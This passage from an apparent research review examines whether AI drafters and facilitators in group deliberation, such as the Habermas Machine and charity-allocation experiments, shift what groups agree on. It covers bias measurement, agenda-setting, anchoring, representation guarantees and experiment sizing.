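Without such a comparison, Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in the statements themselves. They first measured each text's position on its question using Sentence-T5, a language model that converts text into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They converted a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no, and treated the two results as the ends of a line. They then scored every opinion and group statement by how far along that line it fell.

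The bias score for each group and question is the fraction of the machine's statements that fell on the "yes" side of the members' median opinion, which is the middle one when the opinions are ordered by score. If the neighbours' paragraphs score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the median is 5. If six of the machine's eight statements score above 5, the bias score is 6/8, or 0.75.

If biased statements had caused the shifts, members of groups with higher bias scores should have moved toward "yes" more often. The estimated slope was positive (0.11) but not statistically significant (standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). The researchers conclude that this "argues against the claim that LLM bias drives the consistent change in belief".

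A p-value of 0.152 means that a slope at least this far from zero would turn up about 15% of the time if the bias scores had no relationship to opinion change. The result is consistent with the machine having no effect of this kind, but it could also occur if the machine had a moderate effect and the experiment was too small to confirm it. The 95% interval is more informative. It extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly −0.03 to 0.25.

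The slope compares a group in which every statement fell on the "yes" side with one in which none did. At the estimated slope, the share of members moving to "yes" would be about 11 percentage points higher in the first group, and at the top of the interval about 25 points higher. A balanced set of statements scores about 0.5, so a machine whose statements all favoured "yes" would be only half the scale away from balance. Compared with a balanced set, its statements would raise the share moving to "yes" by about 5 or 6 points at the estimated slope and 12 or 13 at the top of the interval.

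Support for easier asylum entry rose by 12 points. On these figures, the kind of bias the test measures could explain the whole rise only if nearly every statement on asylum favoured "yes" and the true slope was at the top of the range. It could explain a quarter or half of the rise under much less extreme conditions, and the data are equally compatible with it explaining none.

Errors in the position scores make the upper limit less certain. The scores of participants' written opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the same people's ratings, so they accounted for about 41% of the variation in ratings. Random error in a measure tends to make its relationships with other measures look weaker. If only 60% of the variation in the bias scores was real, for example, a true slope of 0.18 would appear as 0.11.

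Even a clearly positive slope would not have shown that the machine's statements changed members' opinions. If the supporters of asylum seekers in a group happened to write the best paragraphs, their arguments might have made both the machine's statements and the members' opinions more favourable.

### What the test would miss

The test compares groups with one another, so it can't detect a push that all of them received. If every statement about asylum in all 40 groups had fallen on the "yes" side, every group would have had a bias score of 1, and comparing them could not have shown the statements' effect. The real scores must have varied for the researchers to fit a slope, but the slope reflects only that variation. If the statistical model also gave each question its own baseline, as the researchers' general method suggests, it would have removed much of any lean specific to asylum or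 prisons before estimating the slope.

Comparisons between models that share a lean have the same problem, and using one model to draft for every group is an extreme case. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several popular families add directional bias when they draft or improve texts on a wide range of contested topics. Its mathematical model and simulations also show that such biases can grow as people influence one another through a social network. These findings make it a realistic possibility that all of Chinchilla's statements shared a lean, though they don't show that it had one on asylum.

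Averaging the bias scores would have shown more about whether the statements leaned the same way across groups than correlating the scores with opinion change did. If 80% of the statements on asylum fell on the "yes" side of their group's median, the machine was probably favouring that side, whatever happened to opinions afterwards.

The position score also doesn't measure which reasons a statement gives. Two statements on asylum could both recommend a moderately easier system, one because refugees fill vacancies in hospitals and the other because the present rules waste public money. They might get the same score but lead readers to think about different things. In the co-writing experiments, a model's choice of topics carried over to its users, and the same could happen to people who read, rank and criticise a series of statements.

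The machine introduced some ideas of its own. In a worked example that *habermas machine* takes from the trials' supplementary materials, five people discussed compulsory voting. The winning statement mostly opposed it and proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which no participant had suggested. By the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The proposal may well have been a helpful compromise, but the position score would record only where the statement stood between yes and no, not that the machine had added a policy.

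Some additions were plain errors. Dong and colleagues had to cut stray text from 29 of the 612 winning statements they took from the assembly data. One statement had a sensible paragraph about prisons followed by invented comments in which participants said how well they had worked together and how the tool had helped them overcome their fear of working in groups.

### The evidence in the machine's favour

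In another test, Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of the group statements had position scores within the range of the members' own opinions. The machine therefore hardly ever took a more extreme position than everyone in the group, which would have been a serious failure. The test is weak at detecting smaller leans, because the range of opinions in a divided group is wide. If members' opinions score from 1 to 9, a statement that scores 8 would pass.

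Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions an estimated weight of 0.29, in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The statements therefore reflected minority as well as majority opinions, and the minority's critiques changed the text. In a separate analysis, groups that received more statements on the majority's side did not move significantly further toward the majority (p = 0.37).

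However, a machine could give minorities fair weight on average and still have a political lean. If it always favoured "yes", it would give too much weight to minorities who said yes and too little to minorities who said no. Over many questions, the two errors could cancel out.

The pattern across the nine questions is harder to explain by a simple bias. Support rose for prison reform, asylum, the minimum wage and net zero, as might be expected from a left-leaning machine. But support for encouraging national pride also rose, by 15 points, and opposition to free childcare grew, which a left-leaning machine would be unlikely to cause. A machine that favours every proposal would explain the result on national pride but not the one on childcare. The lack of movement on the European Union is weaker evidence against bias, because people rarely change their minds on questions they settled long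 ago.

In surveys after the deliberations, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome, according to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues. This is evidence against heavy-handed drafting, but weaker evidence against a subtle bias, since most people in the co-writing experiments did not notice a strong one.

Vague wording doesn't seem to explain the high endorsement either. A statement can win approval by saying so little that everyone reads their own opinion into it. Dong and colleagues measured vagueness by having a language model simulate 30 different people and checking whether they agreed on what a text permits or rules out in concrete cases. In groups that had been divided at the start, vaguer statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones. The share of people who disagreed hardly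 changed, though it should have fallen if vagueness was winning over opponents. The simulated readers are a rough substitute for real ones (the correlation with human judgements was 0.48 in a separate test on university speech rules).

A strong and consistent partisan push is unlikely, but a modest lean on particular questions is possible. Such a lean would matter most on asylum, because a large shift in opinion there turned minority support into a narrow majority.

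### Later research

Other researchers have used the public data mainly for different purposes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) combined 301 of the questions with participants' opinions to make 6,020 different prompts for studying how vulnerable and how robust model-written consensus statements are. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) used the assembly data to test methods for choosing a few representative opinions from many. It notes that the public version leaves out participants' political leanings. Researchers who reanalyse the data therefore can't look for a partisan lean by checking whether the rise in support for asylum came from people on the left, on the right or both.

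New experiments with control groups are more informative. In the American trial by Li and colleagues, participants on average became more opposed to live facial recognition by police and to work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Their views on federal funding for public broadcasting did not change. The direction of change was the same in all three conditions, including the one where people watched a video and then talked only to one another. So the pattern seen in the British assembly, where groups moved together on some issues and not on others, can occur without a drafting model.

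From start to finish, opinions also moved by similar amounts, averaging 0.73 points among people who had used the chatbot, 0.76 among those who had written alone and 0.79 among those who had watched the video. The chatbot mostly changed when opinions moved. Before the discussion, 13.8% of its users had switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 6.4% of the video group, which then caught up during the discussion. An organiser who had measured opinions only in the chatbot group, before and after the whole session, could not have known that the chatbot added nothing to the total change. The result can't be carried over to a model that writes the group's statement, because this chatbot had instructions to ask neutral questions and not to supply facts or conclusions.

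In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested models that took part in the discussion itself. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a real donation between three charities. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people did this three times, in random order: once without a model, once with Gemini 2.5 Flash summarising the discussion, and once with the same model asking questions and stepping in when the conversation went wrong.

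The model did not significantly increase agreement, but it had little room to do so because groups already agreed closely after talking on their own. In the first round, the median score after discussion was about 91 out of 100. Together with Li's trial, this suggests that the Habermas Machine's advantage over reading other people's opinions might shrink or disappear if the comparison groups could talk. However, dividing money between good causes is probably easier to agree on than asylum policy.

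The groups' decisions did change. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after discussions with the questioning model than after discussions without a model, and 3.8 points less after discussions with the summarising model. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they looked at nine charities. If their test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the certainty of the result. But both differences were highly significant (p < 0.001), and they could be seen only by comparison with the groups that had no model.

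## Influence on what is agreed without more agreement

In the charity experiment, groups with a model reached no closer agreement than groups without one, but they gave one charity less money. This can happen because most groups would accept any of several outcomes, which leaves the drafter to choose among them.

### The power to propose

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this kind of influence in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which introduced the agenda-setter model. In the model, only one official can propose a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. Voters therefore compare the proposal with the fallback, not with the budget they would like best, so the official can win approval for any budget that voters find slightly better than the fallback.

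Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend 50 and the fallback is 20. If this voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, they will accept anything from 20 to 80. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes just under 80 and wins. With a fallback of 45, the same official could get no more than 55, so the proposer has more power when the fallback is worse for the voter.

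If participants in a deliberation can't agree on a text, they usually go home without a statement after hours of work. Those who want to avoid this will accept a text some distance from their own view. Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's official, a language model doesn't need a goal to have this kind of power. If its drafts lean one way, they will tend to fall on that side of the range participants would accept, whether or not anyone intended it.

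### Five people and many acceptable texts

Suppose five people rate their support for a street closure at 20, 35, 50, 60 and 80 out of 100, and each would accept any text within 40 points of their own position. The person at 20 would accept nothing above 60, and the person at 80 nothing below 40. The other three would accept everything in between, so all five would approve any text from 40 to 60. If three votes were enough, any text from 10 to 90 could pass.

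In this example, each person moves a quarter of the way toward whichever text the group adopts. Before the process, the average position is 49, and the lowest and highest positions are 60 apart.

| | Text at 40 | Text at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept it | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average distance between the text and people's prior views | 19 | 19 |
| Range of positions afterwards | 45 | 45 |
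| Average position afterwards | 46.75 | 51.75 |

Replacing one drafter with the other changes the text by 20 points and the average opinion by 5, but nothing else in the table. Average endorsement is also the same for both drafters if each person's endorsement falls by one point for every point between the text and their own view. Endorsement and convergence therefore don't indicate which way the drafter leaned. The two texts would still be 20 points apart if nobody's opinion had moved.

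Participants could limit this influence by choosing between drafts. A text at 50 would beat either of the others by three votes to two, but participants can choose it only if somebody writes it, and a drafter with a consistent lean might offer only 56, 58 and 60. The simulated election in the Habermas Machine is also limited to the drafts that have been written.

Convergence also gives the drafter a wider choice of texts that the group will accept. After adopting the text at 40, the group's positions run from 25 to 70. If people are as tolerant as before, they will now unanimously accept anything from 30 to 65, so if they return to the same question, a drafter that favors low positions could get them to agree on 30. Real groups won't behave this neatly, and a quarter of the way is an arbitrary figure, but the acceptable range widens whenever people converge and their tolerance stays the same.

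### Starting from one draft

Mediators have long used a procedure that relies on this range. In *Getting to Yes* (1981), the negotiation scholars Roger Fisher and William Ury describe what is now usually called the single-text method. The mediator asks each side about its interests, writes a draft and invites criticism. She keeps rewriting until no further improvement seems possible, and only then asks the sides for a yes or no. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators took Egypt and Israel through about 23 drafts in 13 days. The Habermas Machine's sessions are a much shorter version of the same idea, with one round of written critiques.

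Criticism keeps the group from settling on a text that someone can't accept, but it may do little to move the text once everyone can accept it. If the first draft for the five people stands at 75, the person at 20 objects until the text reaches 60. If the first draft stands at 25, the person at 80 objects until the text reaches 40. The same people, following the same rules, end up with a different text because the first draft was different. In practice, people also criticise texts they would accept, which should pull drafts toward the middle. The critiques in the Habermas Machine trials did change the statements.

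Two texts can also take the same position for different reasons. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares a Swiss party's press release with a statement drafted by a model. The model worked from the positions of simulated lawmakers, which other models had reconstructed from real parliamentary records. Both texts oppose a national climate fund because of its cost. The press release adds that the government already spends 600 million francs on biodiversity. The model's statement leaves this out and argues that the fund would centralise power and put pressure on the cantons. A party member who opposes the fund could sign either text, but the choice would commit them to different arguments in the next debate.

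### Dividing real money

The charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues are the best evidence that something like this happens in live discussions. The two experiments, run in November 2025, had 879 participants, but only 846 different people because about 3% took part twice. Before and after each discussion, participants privately chose how to divide money among nine charities. The researchers donated $7,200 according to these answers and gave more weight to groups that agreed more closely, so participants had a reason to look for agreement.

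One experiment had 204 participants and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, each with a short instruction to move the group toward an exact split. Every group in that experiment had a model, but the larger experiment also included discussions without one. In the larger experiment, agreement on a 100-point scale rose by 28.9 points without a model, 31.8 with a model that summarised and 26.4 with a model that asked questions. Each average has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither model made a detectable difference. The groups with the questioning model gained slightly less than those with none, although Parisi and colleagues describe the models' effects on agreement as consistently positive.

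Participants' ratings showed no sign of a problem either. Satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. When people compared the rounds afterwards, they favoured having a model, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive. However, the three members did not contribute more equally to the conversation, and groups wrote about 14 messages per discussion instead of 15.

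The division of the money did change. The largest reported shift was a 5.5-point drop for the Global Fund for Women. Together, that drop and the smaller one with the summarising model cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 distributed in the larger experiment, or roughly 8% of what it would otherwise have received. This estimate ignores the extra weight for agreement.

### Restated proposals as anchors

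Parisi and colleagues suggest that the models shifted allocations by repeating participants' proposals, including unusual ones. An unusual split mentioned once in a chat may go unnoticed, but when the facilitator repeats it, it becomes a reference point and seems more legitimate. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, because people's later estimates stay close to it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) demonstrated this with a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

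One published transcript shows how a proposal can become the default. The group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One participant proposed 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans, while another had given each animal charity 50% but was willing to change. Gemini repeated both proposals. When the first participant said that 50–50 would also be fine, Gemini asked the group to confirm that split and repeated the numbers in every later message until all three had agreed. It also asked twice whether anyone wanted to give the orphans something. All three had preferred the animals from the start, so the group might well have agreed on 50–50 without a model.

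In another transcript, GPT-5 mini supplied the anchor itself by opening with three ready-made splits, labelled A, B and C. One participant answered "option b", and another later abandoned their own proposal in favour of option C. The summarising model in the larger experiment had instructions not to suggest figures, so any anchoring would have come from participants' own numbers.

Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the experiments didn't test it. Parisi and colleagues arrived at it by reading transcripts and counting frequent words, and never compared a model that repeated unusual proposals with one that didn't. Anchoring also doesn't explain why one charity in particular lost money. With three charities sharing the budget, the average share is about 33%, which leaves more room for unusually high proposals than for unusually low ones. Repeating both kinds should, if anything, raise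 a charity's share. Another untested explanation is that the questioning model often asked people to justify a quick agreement, which might hurt charities whose work is harder to describe. In a discussion without a model, one participant called the women's charity "too vague".

The models shifted allocations more for charities where unassisted people's allocations varied more. Disagreement may have left more outcomes open, but chance would produce the same pattern, because averages of more variable numbers fluctuate more.

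Parisi and colleagues label the whole analysis of allocations exploratory. A p-value below 0.001 would normally remain significant after correcting for 18 comparisons (nine charities under two kinds of facilitation). But if the researchers counted the often identical answers of a group's three members separately, correcting for that would raise a p-value of exactly 0.001 to about 0.06. The actual p-values may be far smaller, so the shift could still be real, but a replication with this comparison planned in advance would be much more convincing.

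Even if the shift is real, it doesn't show that the models moved groups toward their own preferences. No one tested how Gemini would divide the money. Models' writing usually leans progressive, which would predict more money for a women's rights charity, not less. A facilitator can change a decision through habits such as repeating numbers, regardless of which outcome it would favour.

### Guaranteeing representation

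If many texts are acceptable, one remedy is to publish several, so that each part of the group finds its views in one of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Voting theory ordinarily assumes a fixed list of candidates, but here the candidates are all the statements anyone could write, and a language model searches among them.

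Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, so that each represents 20. The method first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate highly, judging each candidate by the lowest rating in the group. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the other 80.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list satisfies what they call balanced justified representation. This means that no group of 20 people can all be assigned statements they rate below a certain level if there is another statement that all of them would rate at or above that level. The other statement can be any possible statement, including one nobody has written.

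The proof assumes that the model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement, and can always find the best statement for a given number of people out of everything that could be written. If a model can't or won't write a certain kind of statement, it may never find the one that would have suited a particular group.

The guarantee is meant for lists and rules out almost nothing for a single statement. One statement for five people counts as neglect only if all five fall below the threshold. A text at 20 in the earlier example therefore passes, because the person at 20 is completely happy with it. The method is stricter than the guarantee. With perfect predictions on a fine scale, it would choose 50, which leaves nobody more than 30 points away. But if people can only approve or disapprove, every text from 40 to 60 ties, and the method breaks ties arbitrarily, so in practice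 the winner would be whichever text the model happened to produce.

A later version of the paper reports a trial from August 2024. GPT-4o wrote five statements on abortion from the survey answers of 100 Americans, and another 100 rated them. The researchers matched 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For comparison, the researchers had simply asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same answers, and that list satisfied 78 people to the same degree.

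Fish and colleagues present the difference as a modest advantage for their method. The similarity between the results matters more for drafter influence, because the two lists contained different views. The simpler list included a call to criminalise abortion in all cases. Five people gave that statement the top rating, higher than they rated the one assigned to them from the other list. An organiser could have published either list and reported that about four in five people felt very well represented. GPT-4o wrote both lists, so the trial doesn't show how far a different model would have changed the content.

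### When the predictions are wrong

GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-level scale, or about 15 points out of 100, although the model put two different ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. In the five-person example, a drafter would have to distinguish a text at 50 from one at 40 or 60, a difference smaller than that average error.

Such errors undermine the original guarantee. In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker one that degrades gradually as the model gets worse. It depends on four quantities:

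- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how many levels lower people may rate the model's statement than the rating it was meant to reach.
- γ is the model's support as a fraction of the support the best possible statement would have had.
- μ allows for the model's habit of writing less than the word limit permits, which makes it overlook longer statements.

A neglected group is then guaranteed protection only if it is 1/(γμ) times the normal size and is missing out by more than 2β + δ levels.

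Suppose predictions are never off by more than one level, statements may fall one level short, the model finds 80% of the possible support, and length causes no problems. The guarantee then protects only groups of at least 25 people, instead of 20, and only against gaps of more than three levels. On a six-level scale, 25 people who would all have given some unwritten statement a 6 could end up with statements they rate at 3, and the guarantee would still hold. Boehmer and colleagues show that no method relying on predictions and statements this inaccurate can guarantee a smaller gap. This is a worst case, and their simulated groups did considerably better.

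The bounds limit the size of the errors but not their direction, so the guarantee can hold even if the model consistently favors one side within those bounds. For example, a model that overrates every progressive statement by one level satisfies the condition β = 1, as does one whose errors are random.

γ reflects how close the model's best statement comes to the best possible one in the number of people who would approve it. If 40 people would approve the best possible statement but only 20 would approve the model's best, γ is 0.5, and a neglected group must be twice the normal size to have a valid complaint. Measuring γ would require knowing the best possible statement, and nobody knows it.

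Boehmer and colleagues tried their method on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The resulting list scored an average of 3.54 on a six-level scale, compared with 3.06 for the best alternative. But the participants never saw the lists. GPT-4o wrote the statements, predicted people's approval and, with a different prompt, supplied the final ratings. The scores would not show a lean that affected all three steps. The two prompts' predictions also correlated only weakly, although both were meant to estimate the same people's opinions.

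Revel and Pénigaud point out that a model both writes the collective statements and estimates the ratings that decide between them. They argue that organisers should use the output to guide further debate, not to settle a binding decision. As a more specific safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on one another's statements alongside the model's list. The organiser would adopt the list only if none of the participants' statements revealed a neglected group. This check uses real votes instead of predictions, but it can't detect a better statement that neither the model nor any participant wrote, or help the organiser choose between two lists that both pass.

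### The order of the opinions

Even the order in which a model reads the opinions could determine which acceptable text it produces. If a drafter gives more weight to the first or last opinion, the five people might get a text at 40 on one run and at 60 on another, even if the drafter has no political lean.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* includes many generated group statements but reports no comparison of statements written from the same opinions in different orders. The drafting model received the simulated Swiss lawmakers' positions in random order. The prompts based on the Habermas Machine data include about 20 random orderings of the opinions on each question, which Tessler and colleagues had created partly to reduce order effects. Shuffling averages out any effect of order across a large dataset, but a real group's opinions usually reach the drafter in only one order,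 so its statement could still depend on that order.

The dissertation does find order effects in a related task, in which models predicted which of two policy proposals Brazilian voters would prefer, using data from the 2022 presidential election. When the two proposals swapped places, some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. These were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, and newer ones may be more consistent. The Habermas Machine and generative social choice also select their statements by predicting which text a person would prefer, so order could influence the agreed text during selection even if it had no effect on the writing.

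## Measuring and limiting the drafter's influence

A drafting model's political lean, a repeated number or a reshuffled list of opinions can each change what a group agrees on. To compare these effects or tell whether a safeguard reduces them, researchers need a measure of influence that doesn't depend on the cause.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

For any group, let Y(A) be the outcome if drafter A writes its texts and Y(B) the outcome if drafter B does, with the same members, question and rules. Drafter influence is the expected difference across the groups that might take part:

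drafter influence = E[Y(A) − Y(B)]

Y can be the position of the agreed text or the average of the members' private opinions some time later. The two need separate estimates, because people may sign a text two points higher without changing their minds.

An organiser who only ever uses drafter A observes something else, the change from the group's average prior view, P:

Y(A) − P = [Y(A) − Y(B)] + [Y(B) − P]

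The five neighbours rose from 5 to 6 with model A. If model B would have brought them to 4, A's influence relative to B is two points. If B would also have brought them to 6, the influence is zero, and if B would have brought them to 7, it is minus one. The organiser sees a rise of one point in every case. Even a thousand sessions with A couldn't distinguish these cases, because they would only measure the total rise more precisely.

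An average can also hide influence. Suppose A's text comes out two points above B's in half the groups and two points below it in the other half. The average difference is zero, even though the choice of drafter changed every group's text, and the average absolute difference is two points. Researchers can calculate the absolute difference for texts by giving both drafters the same opinions, provided they also run A twice to see how much its own drafts vary. They can't calculate it for later opinions, because each group would have to deliberate once with each drafter, and the first deliberation would affect the second.

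### Assigning groups to drafters

The most direct way to measure a drafter's influence is to randomly assign groups to drafters that lean in opposite directions. If both drafters are the same model with different hidden instructions, as in the 2023 co-writing experiment, any gap in the outcomes comes from the instructions. Comparing two companies' models is more useful for choosing which one to use, but those models also differ in speed and in the length and tone of their drafts.

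No published experiment appears to have assigned whole groups to drafters with opposite political leans and then compared the members' private opinions. The smaller charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues comes close, since each of its 68 groups used three different models in random order, but its main outcome was agreement. They also report that Gemini raised the share going to an animal welfare charity compared with groups that had no model. However, the groups without a model were in the other experiment, so groups were not randomly assigned to use Gemini or no model.

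In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a non-political game, describing the same abstract shape to a series of random partners over 40 rounds. The final descriptions were about equally similar to one another whether models made up 12.5% or 75% of the players. But at 12.5%, players settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and about 80% of expressions compared the shape to something real. At 75%, they settled on "triangle" and "square", and 5% of expressions made such a comparison.

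Chen and colleagues then kept the models at a third of the players and changed only their instructions. When the models had to adopt more of their partners' wording, a measure of how much they shaped the ideas relative to the vocabulary fell by 43%. The degree of convergence did not detectably change. The models were players, not drafters, and nobody had an opinion at stake. The 12.5% condition had only three models, which implies about 24 players in all.

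A model instructed to be neutral is an unreliable baseline for these comparisons, as Fisher, Feng and colleagues found with single users. In simulations from *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), such a model led like-minded groups to less extreme views than they reached by themselves.

### Giving the same opinions to several drafters

A replay takes much less work. Researchers give several drafters the same opinions, written by a real group, and compare the resulting texts. Any difference between the texts must come from the drafters or from randomness in their output.

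The clearest example so far, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, covers edits to single posts rather than group opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to edit human-written texts while preserving their voice and meaning, then subtracted each original's position from that of the edited version. One of Google's Gemma models moved posts toward "in favour" on every topic in the main dataset except atheism. The opinions that models gave when asked directly were a poor guide to their edits (a correlation of 0.41), so a political questionnaire can't replace a replay. On atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts against it.

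Studies that give a whole group's opinions to different models have mostly measured the quality of the summaries rather than which way they lean. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave 18 models the opinions of 300 Americans on each of ten questions. It used a trained scoring model to rate each summary on how well it represented each opinion and on its informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy. The models scored similarly, from 0.55 for the worst to 0.62 for the best on a scale from 0 to 1. But two summaries with opposite leans could both score 0.6, so similar scores are weak evidence of how much the drafter influenced the summaries.

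A comparison of the summaries with the original opinions showed that, on tariffs, every model represented people who believed they held a minority view less well than it represented everyone else, by up to 0.08 points.

Replay can also show whether the order of the opinions matters, which seems to depend on the task. The 18-model study found no meaningful effect of order in its main analysis, although its introduction lists order bias among the models' weaknesses. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), all five models neglected speakers from the middle of a debate when they summarised it in one pass. Most also covered left-of-centre speakers more fully. Debates are probably longer and less uniform than lists of short survey answers, which could explain the different results on order.

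The method works best for a first draft. Members critique the draft they read, so their critiques can't simply be reused for another drafter's version. A replay also doesn't show what people would have thought after reading the new text. Simulating the participants as well is risky. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) matched 100 human groups with groups of models, giving each model one participant's initial answer to a logic puzzle. The simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human ones. About a fifth of the humans had never posted a message, while the models almost always did.

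A tilt in the texts can also have a larger or smaller effect on opinions once people react to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with two quantities. Each person gives a weight λ to their original opinion and the rest to what others appear to think. The drafter keeps a fraction m of each opinion and moves it the rest of the way toward a fixed point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion is the initial tilt multiplied by

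(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6, so a tilt of 5 points out of 100 produces a shift of about 8 points. With λ = 0.6, the same tilt produces a shift of about 3 points. These figures assume unlimited rounds of exchange, and a one-hour session would produce much smaller shifts.

### Human drafters and later opinions

Including a study arm with human drafters can reveal a bias that all the available models share. This arm needs many drafters, because a comparison with one person would partly measure that person's own politics. Parisi and colleagues left out human drafters partly for this reason, and partly because hardly anyone would hire a professional for a five-minute discussion. The members of each group should also see only one drafter's work, unlike in the Habermas Machine trials.

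One large experiment assigned whole groups to a human or a model, but as a facilitator rather than a drafter. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event when no member had all the relevant information. Some groups had no help, some received a single written reminder to share what they knew, and the rest had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o got groups to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly changed the final choice.

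*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a different result from a similar task. Among groups with a model, 56.5% picked the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. With only 46 groups per condition, the size of the improvement is very uncertain (the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 6.28). Both tasks have a correct answer, so the researchers could tell whether a changed decision was a better one. If a group were deciding whether to close a street, there would be no correct answer to compare against, and researchers couldn't tell in the same way whether a change caused by the model was an improvement.

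Private ratings separate what people think from what they are willing to sign. Members should rate the issue itself privately on the day of the deliberation and again weeks later. If two drafters produce texts two points apart but members' private opinions match, the choice of drafter affected only the text. If the opinions differ on the day but match a month later, the effect on them was temporary. Parisi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both collected answers privately, but only within a single session, so neither experiment shows whether changes in a group's opinions last.

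### How many groups an experiment needs

The writing assistants of 2023 each shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two drafters, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with independent participants needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people per arm

Opinions within a group aren't independent, because members read the same statement and react to one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in opinions that lies between groups rather than within them. For groups of k people, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With groups of five and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so each arm needs about 549 people, or 110 groups.

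| Intraclass correlation | People per arm | Groups of five per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 549 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 863 | 173 |
| 1 | 1,962 | 392 |

In the last row, all members of a group end up with the same opinion, so each group counts as a single observation. Convergence within groups raises ρ, so the more agreement a process produces, the more groups researchers need to find out whether the drafter influenced it.

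A study that records members' prior views can recruit far fewer groups. If those views correlate at 0.7 with later opinions, both for individuals and for group averages, adjusting for them removes about half the variation in later opinions and reduces the number of groups needed per arm from 110 to 56. Delayed measures require more groups because some members don't respond. If 30% don't answer the later survey, the number needed without adjusting for prior views rises from 110 to about 140.

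Parisi and colleagues needed fewer groups because each group experienced every condition. The number required for such paired comparisons is (z₁ + z₂)² / d², where z₁ and z₂ are determined by the significance level and the power, and d is the size of the difference, measured in standard deviations. With their settings, this gives 86 groups for the smaller experiment and 264 for the larger. Only 68 and 225 groups finished, and the calculation covered agreement, not the division of the money. The pairing worked because the groups discussed different charities in each round. It wouldn't work for a group deciding a single question, such as whether to close its street, because the group can't start again with another drafter once it has decided.

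### Equal amounts of change in different directions

The trial by Li and colleagues is relatively large, with 1,173 people in 391 groups. Before the discussions, a chatbot asked participants to separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and to imagine how an opponent might reason. It told those who wanted facts to look them up themselves.

Li and colleagues found that groups had better discussions after using the chatbot. They scored messages on how well people justified their claims, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had written down their thoughts alone. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The scores may overstate the benefit because the same model, Gemma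 4, served as both the chatbot and the main judge, and people who had just talked with it may have picked up habits that it rates highly. The researchers did check Gemma 4's scores against another model's and against human readings of 108 messages.

Total opinion change was about the same in every arm (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points), which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. But these averages, like those in DeliberationBench, leave out the direction of change. If everyone in one arm moved up by 0.75 points and everyone in another moved down by 0.75, both arms would show a change of 0.75, even though their average opinions had moved 1.5 points apart.

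The direction of the average change on each policy is better evidence. It did not differ between the arms, which makes a strong effect of the chatbot unlikely. But each arm had only about 40 groups per policy. If ρ was 0.1, the smallest gap that a comparison of that size could reliably detect is about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the effect of the 2023 writing assistants. Pooling the three policies would add precision, but if the chatbot made people more favourable to one policy and less favourable to another, those effects would cancel out.

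### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

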